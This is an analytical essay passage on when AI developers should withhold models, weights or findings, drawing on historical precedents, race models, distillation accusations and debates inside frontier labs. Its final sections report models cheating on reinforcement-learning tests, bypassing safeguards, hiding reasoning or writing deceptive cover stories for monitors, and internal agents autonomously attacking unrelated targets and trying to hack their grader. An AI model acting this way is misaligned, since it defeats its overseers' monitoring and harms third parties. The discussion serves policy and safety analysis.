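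Marginal risk is the better guide to what a single release will do, because a developer that holds back a model protects nobody if everyone can get an equivalent elsewhere. A legislator can change what all developers do, and so should consider the risk from the whole field.

### Four precedents

In early 1939, soon after the discovery of fission, the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to stop publishing results relevant to a chain reaction. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and in April physicists in Germany alerted their government to the possibility of a bomb. By mid-1940 American journals were sending fission papers to a committee that could delay them. One withheld result concerned graphite, a possible reactor material. German scientists made their own measurement, wrongly concluded that graphite was unsuitable, and relied on scarce heavy water. Historians disagree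 about how much this error mattered, because Germany never gave its project resources on the American scale.

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that fission papers had disappeared from Western journals, inferred from their absence that there was a secret weapons project, and wrote to Stalin. Soviet spies then penetrated the Manhattan Project, which officials had hidden even from most of Congress, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Secrecy probably delayed the Soviet bomb by some years, though this was in wartime and for a technology with no good defence.

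In 1976 and 1977 American academics published cryptographic methods that let strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. An employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, warned a professional society in 1977 that publishing such work might break export law. The government also briefly imposed secrecy orders on some inventors. In 1981 a study group recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the agency for review, but the field kept growing.

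British government mathematicians had discovered the central methods by 1973 and kept them secret until 1997. Their secrecy delayed public knowledge by only about four years. A longer delay would have done much harm, because these methods came to protect online banking and shopping. The NSA's fear was reasonable from its position, since strong codes make spying harder. But the information helped defenders far more than attackers, and the agency was a poor judge of this because it did much of the attacking.

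In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. In December a US advisory board recommended that journals publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. In January 2012 researchers in the field paused similar experiments for 60 days, a pause that eventually lasted a year. In March the board reviewed revised papers and dropped its objection to publishing the details, although it was divided over Fouchier's paper. Both papers were published in full by the end of June.

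Officials had hoped to give the details only to scientists who needed them, but found no practical and lawful way to do it. That left a choice between publishing everything and publishing nothing. No known attack has used the papers, but this is weak reassurance because very few people would attempt one and the harm could be enormous. For AI developers, the practical lesson is to set up a channel for restricted sharing before they need it.

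**Software flaws.** Security researchers once argued over whether to publish flaws at once or leave the timing to the software's maker, who might do nothing for years. Most now use a compromise called *coordinated disclosure*, in which they tell the maker first and publish after a deadline. CERT, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, adopted a 45-day limit in 2000. Google's Project Zero has used 90 days since 2014, and by 2019 it reported that makers had fixed more than 95% of the flaws in time. In 2021 it added up to 30 more days so that users could install the patch. Of the four precedents, this one has the shortest delays and has been the most successful, partly because the deadline puts pressure on the only party able to fix the flaw.

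### GPT-2 and non-disclosure by default

OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce fake news and reviews, so it released the model in stages, publishing increasingly large versions between February and 5 November 2019. It described this approach using terms from software disclosure.

In August two master's students at Brown University, rather than wait for GPT-2's release, published their own version to show that withholding it was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, told Shevlane and Dafoe that publication delays for software flaws were often only about a month. Richard Socher of Salesforce, which published a similar model, argued that researchers needed access to such tools to guard against their misuse. But the students' success showed only that capable people could rebuild GPT-2 from a description, not that they or a propagandist could have invented it.

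When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had found no strong evidence of misuse. This could mean that the staged release worked or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. In a survey at Cornell University, readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next smaller version, so the last stage of the delay withheld only a slightly more convincing model. The delay also did little harm, since few people needed GPT-2 for anything urgent, and OpenAI used the time to study how to detect the model's output.

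The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that worked on the mathematics of alignment, went much further in November 2018. It announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them. MIRI was more concerned about an idea hazard than about criminals. An insight into how minds work might help other developers build powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it safe. MIRI also hoped its researchers would think more freely if they did not have to ask at every step whether a thought was safe to share.

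In December 2020 MIRI said that its main undisclosed line of research had largely failed. Outsiders can't tell whether the secrecy prevented any harm, or whether criticism from other researchers would have revealed the problems sooner. MIRI's policy required a reason to publish rather than a reason to withhold, and it set no date for reconsidering. MIRI was a small institute with no product, so it could keep its research secret without gaining power over anyone. If a company applied the same default to a model it was using, the policy would let it stay closed for as long as it liked.

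### The restricted release of Mythos

The most important recent test of the case for withholding is Anthropic's decision not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The company argued that other developers would soon have similar models, so defenders needed a head start. It offered the roughly 50 organisations in Project Glasswing up to $100 million in usage credits.

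Simon Willison, an independent software developer, agreed at the time that the restriction was needed, in a post titled *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) support the claim that the model gave its users new capabilities. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. Neither network had active defences, so these results do not show how the model would perform against a well-guarded target.

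Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June. The company then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It said the bottleneck was now verifying, reporting and patching flaws rather than finding them. The announcement doesn't give the total number of flaws fixed, which would show how well the partners used the delay. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would need such tools, while about 200 had them. The restriction postponed the defensive benefit for everybody else, as well as the danger.

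When Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June, it also launched Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, for approved users. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers look for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to a weaker model. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal way around the classifiers, although AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. A US export order interrupted access that month, but Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, such as Cisco, kept the Preview. Officials later cleared more than 100 American organisations for Mythos 5, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). In October, Anthropic replaced the partner list with three access tiers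 that security professionals can apply for.

The general public waited nine weeks after the April announcement for a model of this class, and the version with fewer safeguards remains restricted. Anthropic gave its reason for withholding the model, allowed some defenders to use it, and ended the general restriction once it had safeguards it trusted. Few other closed periods have involved all three steps.

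### Rediscovery, theft and copying

Withholding a dangerous finding may seem pointless if someone else will soon make the same discovery. Mythos Preview had a rival within weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI found OpenAI's model had reached a similar level, and by 13 May the security expert Bruce Schneier had noted that GPT-5.5 was generally available (*OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, Schneier 2026). AISI saw such abilities as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, which makes rediscovery likely whenever several companies are close to the frontier.

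A rival that hosts its model, however, can still watch for misuse and block accounts, which it can't do once anybody can download the weights. An attacker who wants no supervision therefore has to wait until someone publishes comparable weights. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put this delay at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The estimate has held up since. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a Chinese model whose weights came out in November, five months after Mythos 5.

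Some doubt that even this delay was worth much. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in the autumn that if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". By the time he wrote, an open model called GLM-5.3 had reached the same level, and more than a month after its release he saw little public sign of damage. "Black October", a wave of critical flaws in widely used software, followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it.

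One weakness in Lambert's comparison is that defenders had already been using Mythos Preview for months when GLM-5.3 came out. The aftermath is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened without that head start. The events of October don't prove him wrong either, since somebody is often already fixing a flaw by the time it is published. He also points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. The evidence suggests that early publication would have done real damage, but it doesn't show how much.

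Theft is a more serious objection to withholding. If a thief copies a withheld model, attackers have it without safeguards while most defenders don't have it at all. The NSA reportedly kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for more than five years so that it could use it for spying. The agency's tool for exploiting the flaw leaked in April 2017. Microsoft had issued a patch a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it, and in May criminals used the flaw to spread the WannaCry ransomware to hospitals and businesses around the world. A longer delay gives thieves more time to steal a model, so a developer that can't protect its weights has a much weaker case for a long one.

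Attackers can also copy a model through its outputs. In *distillation*, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers to acquire some of its abilities without seeing the weights. This risk is an argument for withholding, because outsiders can't collect answers from a model they can't use. Fable 5's classifiers screen for signs of distillation as well as hacking. Anthropic says it worries that the copies would lack safeguards, but the screening also protects its business from cheaper competitors. Distillation is therefore a better argument for limiting bulk use than for keeping everyone out.

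### How long, and for what

These objections don't refute the argument from misuse, but each limits how long withholding helps. Withholding protects people only until a rival, thief or imitator makes the same ability available to attackers, and it has a lasting benefit only if defenders use that time to prepare.

| What a developer might withhold | Delay that misuse can justify | What should end the delay |
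|---|---|---|
| Details of a software flaw | About 90 days, plus up to 30 for installing the patch | An installed patch, or the deadline |
| Public access to a hosted model that is good at hacking | Weeks to a few months | Adequate safeguards, or an equivalent public model |
| The weights of such a model | Around half a year at the current pace | Comparable weights from someone else |
| Details that would help someone make a biological weapon | No fixed limit | An effective defence that people can obtain |
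| The model's existence, general test results and internal uses | Days, to remove hazardous details | Completion of that check |

The figures for AI models are based largely on hacking, where the evidence is best, and they will change if the gap between closed and open models does. Dangerous findings in biology justify the longest secrecy because there may never be a fix. Even so, the argument is only for withholding specific details and the weights or unsafeguarded access that would supply them. A developer that can reliably block dangerous requests, as Anthropic tries to do in Fable 5, has no reason on these grounds to withhold the whole model.

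It is harder to decide whether to withhold a new training method. If only a handful of people could have discovered it, secrecy might delay dangerous uses for years, as MIRI hoped. But usually only the company that discovered it can judge how many others could have, and that company profits from concluding that nobody else is close.

The argument for withholding dangerous findings is weakest as a reason to hide that a model exists. News of a new ability can encourage imitators, as Bostrom warned, but GPT-5.5 followed Mythos Preview so quickly that OpenAI must already have been far along in developing it. Anthropic published its test results on the day it denied the public access to the model, and the results gave attackers no way to run it. The danger of misuse by outsiders also doesn't justify a company keeping its own use of a model secret for months.

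## How openness affects a race between developers

Some advocates of secrecy worry more about other AI companies than about criminals. If several developers are competing to build a very powerful model first, whatever the leader shares may help the others catch up. The leader may then feel unable to take the time to make its model safe. On this view, secrecy can reduce danger even when nobody would misuse the information. This argument holds only if openness brings rivals closer and closer rivals take more risks, and both depend on what the developer shares.

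### What each kind of openness changes

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) was probably the first academic analysis of the question. He mostly used "openness" to mean publishing code and scientific findings promptly. A laboratory that publishes voluntarily probably speeds up the field, because other researchers don't have to repeat its work, but a law forcing every company to publish might not, because companies fund research partly for the profits they expect from keeping it to themselves. Bostrom thought any effect on speed would be modest.

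He was more concerned about the leader's margin. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so more developers end up near the front. In one of his examples, the controls for a powerful AI take six months to build and test after the rest of the system is finished. A leader can do this work and still be first with a year's margin, but not with a month's. The same problem arises if a safe system runs more slowly than an unsafe one. With more developers near the front, it is more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

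The table applies Bostrom's reasoning to each kind of disclosure.

| What a developer shares | Speed of progress | Leader's margin | Leader's room to slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific findings and code | Probably a little faster if one developer volunteers them; unclear if a law requires them | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| Data | Often little change, because many datasets suit only one application | Shrinks if the data is hard to replace | Shrinks with the margin |
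| Safety methods | Little change, unless they also reveal how to build better models | Little change | Grows, because safety work takes less time |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Faster if rivals respond by racing harder | No direct change | Uncertain, since outsiders can prepare and supervise but rivals may speed up |
| Goals and governance | Little change | Little change | Grows if rivals expect to share the benefits |

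Bostrom thought sharing safety methods was clearly good as long as it did not give away too much else. That condition can be hard to meet, since a safety method may also make models easier to sell, as training on human preferences did. Still, Bostrom had a reason to think outsiders contribute more to safety than to capability. A developer soon finds out if its model can't do a task, but it can go on believing the model is safe until something goes wrong, so it needs a second opinion more on safety than on capability.

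Early openness does little harm, because findings published long before the decisive stage of a race would have spread by then anyway. A developer could therefore start open and close later, roughly as OpenAI did. But a developer that keeps the option to close can't credibly promise to share what it eventually builds. Bostrom thought such promises valuable because a company that expects to benefit from a rival's success has less reason to neglect safety. He also suggested that developers might own shares in one another.

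### A race between two teams

Bostrom had already helped to express the worry about close races mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

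A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and their enmity is 0.5. In equilibrium, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Here that is 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 0.4, so the probability of disaster is 60%.

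The laggard's options explain this result. To overtake a leader with a safety level of 0.4, the laggard must make up the gap of 0.2 by reducing its own safety to just under 0.2. Winning this way is worth just under 0.2 to it. Staying behind is worth 0.2, because the laggard gets 0.5 whenever the leader succeeds, which happens 40% of the time. It therefore gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.3. Winning would then be worth just under 0.3 and staying behind only 0.25, so the laggard would reduce its safety to overtake.

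With a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader could maintain complete safety. If it published its methods and its lead fell to 0.1, its safety level would drop to 0.2 and the risk of disaster would rise to 80%. Enmity matters just as much. If the lead stayed at 0.2 but enmity fell to 0.25, the leader's safety level would rise to 0.8. So sharing methods could in principle make the race safer, if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead.

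### What the teams know about each other

Publishing a method can shrink a developer's lead. Publishing test results changes what rivals believe about that lead, even if its size stays the same. Armstrong and colleagues examined the effect of beliefs by comparing three conditions: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows them all.

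Teams that know nothing all choose the same safety level, μ ÷ (*ne*), where *n* is the number of teams. A team that knows only its own capability, *x*, chooses *x* ÷ (*ne* − *e* + 1), so weaker teams take greater risks. Both formulas have an upper limit of 1. With public information, the risk depends on the gap between the top two teams. For two teams, the paper's formulas give these average risks of disaster:

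| Enmity | Maximum capability (μ) | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A higher maximum lowers the risk because skill then counts for more than corner-cutting.

Armstrong and colleagues emphasised that extra information can increase the danger, and Bostrom later cited their model as a reason for caution about revealing capabilities. But in the model's safest condition, teams don't know their own abilities. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth for AI researchers in 2013, though it hardly describes companies that constantly test their AI systems.

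A company deciding whether to publish its results is choosing between the last two columns. Publication is safer in the first row, because a leader that is well ahead can see that it has room for precautions. Private knowledge is at least as safe in the other three rows. The model therefore gives no general reason to hide capabilities.

The case for hiding methods is stronger because sharing them can turn distant followers into serious competitors. When all capabilities are public, extra competitors always add risk. With five teams instead of two, the risk in the first row rises from 42% to 67%.

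### When the better team can lose

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. It models two states racing to build a dangerous technology, such as a biological weapon or powerful AI, and adds a quantity called decisiveness, *m*. A state whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*md*)). With a score advantage of 0.2, a state has a 55% chance of winning if *m* is 1 and an 88% chance if *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the state with the higher score becomes certain to win, and the leader's safety level is again its lead divided by the enmity.

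When luck matters more, a state gains less by cutting corners, so both states usually take more care. They adjust faster if they know each other's capabilities. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' plotted example, with an enmity of 0.9, public information was safer than private information whenever the race's decisiveness, *m*, was below about 6. At that level, a score advantage of 0.2 gives a 77% chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues concluded that publishing capabilities makes a race more dangerous only when the race is highly decisive.

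They expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high near the end. Leading AI companies have repeatedly overtaken one another, which suggests that small leads have not been very decisive so far. That could change if a model sped up work on its successor so much that no competitor could catch up with the company that had it. The case for hiding capabilities would then be much stronger.

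Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. If the loser's tests can cause a disaster as well, the race becomes more dangerous, because each state benefits less from its own caution. This version is closer to AI development, where the second-best company's model can also do damage.

### Secrecy and exaggerated fears

Teams in these models may lack information, but they never believe anything false. Real rivals have to guess, and may overestimate each other. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union concealed the size of its missile force while boasting about it. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said in 1957 that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union would have hundreds as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, when the Americans discovered their mistake, they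 had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

Emery-Xu and colleagues, who tell this story, think credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the build-up. They also quote Albert Einstein, who said in 1947 that he would have done nothing to promote the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Misreading is still a danger with AI. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that one side's reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other.

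However, accurate information that could prevent a race may not stop one that already has its own supporters and budget. The United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, long after it had learned the truth about the Soviet arsenal, and the Manhattan Project continued after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. Accurate information can also start a race. The United States gave its satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, then launched its own satellite four months later.

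A rival may give up if it sees proof that it is far behind, but may work harder if the proof shows that it is close. Either way, it has to believe the evidence. Khrushchev's claims were alarming partly because nobody could check them, and rivals can't check a company's announcement about its own secret model either. A report by an outside evaluator would do more to correct a rival's fears.

### Do rivals have any speed in reserve?

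News of a competitor's progress can speed up a developer only if that developer was not already going as fast as it could. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used to think that announcing milestones on the way to AGI would make rivals race harder. He defines AGI as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. In April 2025, he wrote in the group's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that he now expected rivals to race "pretty much as hard as they can regardless".

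He also expected the Chinese government to find out about American advances whether or not the American public did, as the Soviet Union had with the Manhattan Project. He now favours telling the public what the latest models can do and letting scientists study them, while keeping the weights away from terrorists. His main objection to this had concerned rivals, and he dropped it when he changed his mind about them. He also favours openness because he sees dangers in unsupervised development and concentrated power.

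Kokotajlo's claim about speed would have been wrong a few years earlier. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's management declared a "code red", and within five months the company announced a merger of its two main AI laboratories. Google evidently could have been moving faster. A company that already spends all the money it can raise on chips has less room to speed up. But news of a rival's success may help it raise more, and its researchers may learn from the news which of several approaches is worth pursuing. Kokotajlo is probably right that an announcement would change less now than in 2022, but it could still have some effect.

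The argument about spies has some support too. *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* reports that security experts at major laboratories have told Kokotajlo that China has probably already penetrated their companies and could take anything it really wanted. This is second-hand testimony from unnamed people, but they are in a position to know.

Even successful spying takes time to pay off. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that spying sped up the Soviet bomb by a year or two, but the Soviet Union still tested its first bomb four years after the United States. American companies also presumably know less about one another than a foreign intelligence service knows about them. Secrecy might therefore preserve a company's lead over its domestic competitors while doing little to hide its progress from China.

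A longer lead may not make everyone safer. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a game in which they could develop a technology safely or unsafely. Players who fell behind were drawn to the unsafe option, even at substantial risk to themselves, because it gave them a chance to recover. The result comes from exploratory analyses of a simplified game, so it is only suggestive.

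A mathematical model supports a similar pattern between bitter enemies. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* implies that a wider gap between competitors increases the risk when enmity is high and reduces it when enmity is low. A leader that used secrecy to extend its lead might then develop its own AI more carefully while its rivals became more reckless.

The leader could instead share some of its knowledge to help keep the laggard out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

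### Distillation and the cost of release

A developer can lose part of its lead without publishing any methods. Once its model is on sale, rivals can train their own models on its answers, which is called distillation. American accusations against Chinese companies in 2026 are the main evidence of how much this matters.

Just Security reports that in February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through more than 24,000 fake accounts. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published by a Washington think tank in October, includes a later accusation against Alibaba and puts the total at 44.8 million exchanges or more. All these counts come from Anthropic. SCSP also reports that MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release. If so, the release began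 to help a competitor almost immediately.

The most prominent case is Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, five weeks after Anthropic's Fable 5. K3 beat Fable 5 in one set of coding tests, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) reports that the official, Michael Kratsios, soon said Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation and said distillation was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

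In September three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, repeated the accusation about K3 and named six Chinese companies. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes distillation as the core of these companies' strategy. Some of its details are hard to reconcile. For example, it dates DeepSeek's copying to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of copied models includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025.

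Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped. In a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a US official called it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

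The timing favours the more modest estimate. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability, SCSP shows the best American model about 26 points ahead of the best Chinese one in September 2023 and only about 3 points ahead in January 2025. Most of this narrowing came before the campaigns that the agencies describe, which they date from "at least late 2024". The American lead then grew to about 9 points by November 2025, while the alleged copying continued. K3 later scored 158 to Fable 5's 163. Moonshot could hardly have built K3 mainly from Fable 5's answers in five weeks, though it could have used them in the last stages of training.

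Distillation is still a real drawback of release, but the harm comes from access on a huge scale. Publishing test scores or letting safety researchers run supervised experiments does not hand over millions of training examples. The agencies' three immediate recommendations were to detect suspicious accounts, alter the answers those accounts receive and share intelligence about them. None of these requires a company to withhold its models from everyone.

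### How much a lead can buy

A lead protected by secrecy helps safety only if the leader uses it to take precautions and it lasts long enough. Eli Lifland, a colleague of Kokotajlo's, argues that reducing the risks of superintelligent AI to a very low level would require many years of slower development, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. He made this argument on 1 December in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), a reply to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A lead of some months could allow a short delay, such as a waiting period before a company uses a new model for AI research, but for a slowdown lasting years, the leader would need its rivals to slow down too.

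Secrecy makes such an agreement harder to reach, because each side needs some assurance about what the other is doing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would encourage secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams might lock up their private knowledge in some races, but added in a footnote that this could interfere with building the trust an agreement requires.

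## A long closed period as time for safety work

A developer with a lead can release its model and earn money from it, or hold the model back and use the time for safety work. The safety case for holding back is that a release puts commercial pressure on the company. Customers expect a new version, investors expect revenue the next quarter, and engineers who might have studied the model's faults build features for it instead. Competitors also train on its answers. A company with nothing on sale avoids most of this. It can keep testing for as long as it finds problems, tighten security around the weights, and retrain the model if it seems to be pursuing the wrong aims.

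Extra time is also more useful than it used to be. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive writes that a pause made little sense to him in 2023 because nobody could say what researchers would do with the time. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, and he compares studying their alignment then to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He argues for slower development across the industry, not for secrecy, but a company that wants a long closed period can use the same argument.

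The case has four premises. The developer must have a lead, or someone else will release a similar model first. It must spend that lead on safety rather than on the next model. Its staff must be able to find and fix the important problems without outside users. Finally, the model must not be stolen or do damage outside the company.

### Safe Superintelligence and the "straight shot"

Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) has followed this reasoning furthest. Ilya Sutskever, who had argued in 2016 that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, left OpenAI in May 2024 and announced SSI the next month with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. On its website, SSI promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", an AI far more capable than people. It planned to sell nothing before then. The founders wrote that they could "scale in peace" without product cycles or short-term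 commercial pressures.

They intended to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, but did not explain how anyone would measure whether safety was ahead. As Hetzner noted in *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman* (2024), it was also unclear how the company would pay its bills.

In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that SSI had raised $3 billion. Rivals had raised much more, but he argued that the gap in research spending was smaller, because those companies also pay for salespeople, product engineers and the chips that serve their customers. Patel replied that, by public estimates, OpenAI alone was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments. Having no customers saves a company money and attention, but it doesn't put the company ahead of its rivals. SSI has not shown the public a model, so outsiders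 can't tell whether it is ahead.

When Patel asked whether the plan was still to go straight to superintelligence, Sutskever said "Maybe." He still saw merit in staying out of the "rat race", which forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But he said SSI might change course because superintelligence could take a long time to build, and because he saw great value in having the most powerful AI out in the world where people could see it. He said that even an interesting essay about AI doesn't compare to watching an AI do things.

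Over the previous year he had come to put more weight on deploying AI "incrementally and in advance". He thought even most people who work on AI can't imagine what future systems will be like. He predicted that once AI felt powerful to them, companies would become much more paranoid about safety, and governments and the public would want to do something. He added that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release, so the question was what to release first.

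SSI still had no product in July 2026, when Nvidia took a substantial stake in it. SSI said the money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months, according to Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026). A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put SSI's total funding at $7 billion and reported that it might be about to show a product. Investors who have put in that much will presumably want a return, so SSI has mostly postponed commercial pressure.

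### The case for gradual release

Most leading companies have taken the opposite approach, which OpenAI calls "iterative deployment". They release a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last. This gives people time to adjust and lets the developer correct failures while they are still small.

In the same interview, Patel said he could not think of another branch of engineering in which people had made the end product safer mostly by thinking about how to make it safe. Airliners crash far less often per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs in the Linux operating system are much harder to find. Patel argued that both improved mainly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them. He saw no reason why superhuman AI would be different, especially as nobody yet knows how people will use it.

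His argument challenges the premise that a developer can do the safety work alone, and experience with released models supports him. For example, OpenAI's testing did not stop ChatGPT from revealing its training data to outsiders. But the comparison with aircraft has limits. Manufacturers test a new design extensively before it carries passengers, and after a crash the industry can investigate and improve the next aircraft. Nobody can learn this way from an irreversible disaster. Use also reveals some faults better than others. Millions of customers will soon notice if a model gives bad medical advice, but they may never notice that it would sabotage its developer's research if it behaves well with them.

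*Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), a post from the AI Futures Project, answers part of this objection. By the time a company is deciding whether to release an AI that could take over the world, the AI's aims will already depend on the earlier model that helped build it, so a safety check just before release may come too late. Withholding the AI from the public does nothing about that earlier step. It also gives society less time to understand what is coming and denies outside researchers strong models for safety work. The post tentatively argues that giving access to a few selected partners would miss most of the benefits of public release.

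The post tentatively recommends that companies not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. It concedes that delay is probably good for preventing misuse in the near term, and that release speeds up other companies' AI research, which is plausibly the biggest drawback of releasing. These are two of the main reasons a company might give for a closed period. Still, by the post's reasoning, a long closed period would work as a safety measure only if the company restrained its own use of the model as well as everyone else's.

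### The debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI

By late 2026 employees of the leading companies were arguing over whether to release their next models. On 24 November Mills reported in Axios, citing more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates, that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The companies had struggled to make these models safe enough to release, and many employees no longer believed that they could. Some people proposed keeping future frontier models for internal use only, and others questioned whether to train new ones.

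Much of the worry concerned how companies train and monitor models. In reinforcement learning, a model earns rewards for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating on them, sometimes by bypassing safeguards. Developers have relied on a model's written reasoning to catch such behaviour. But according to the sources, the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning entirely or written a deceptive "cover story" for their human monitors.

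An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company is responsible for its models from training onward, including when it uses them itself. The spokesperson also said Anthropic might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and cited a recent delay in training.

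The sources are anonymous, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones. Their accounts are therefore better evidence that the debate exists than of how many people take each side. The two proposals also address different dangers. Keeping a model internal makes sense if the danger is misuse by customers. If the model deceives the people who monitor it, using it internally puts it among the systems where it could do the most damage. Employees who fear this have more reason to oppose training or using the model than selling it.

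Events in July had already cast doubt on the premise that an unreleased model stays contained. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) recount in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* that Hugging Face announced an autonomous cyberattack on its infrastructure on 16 July. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried it out during internal testing. Amodei described a swarm of AI agents attacking targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task, and trying to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

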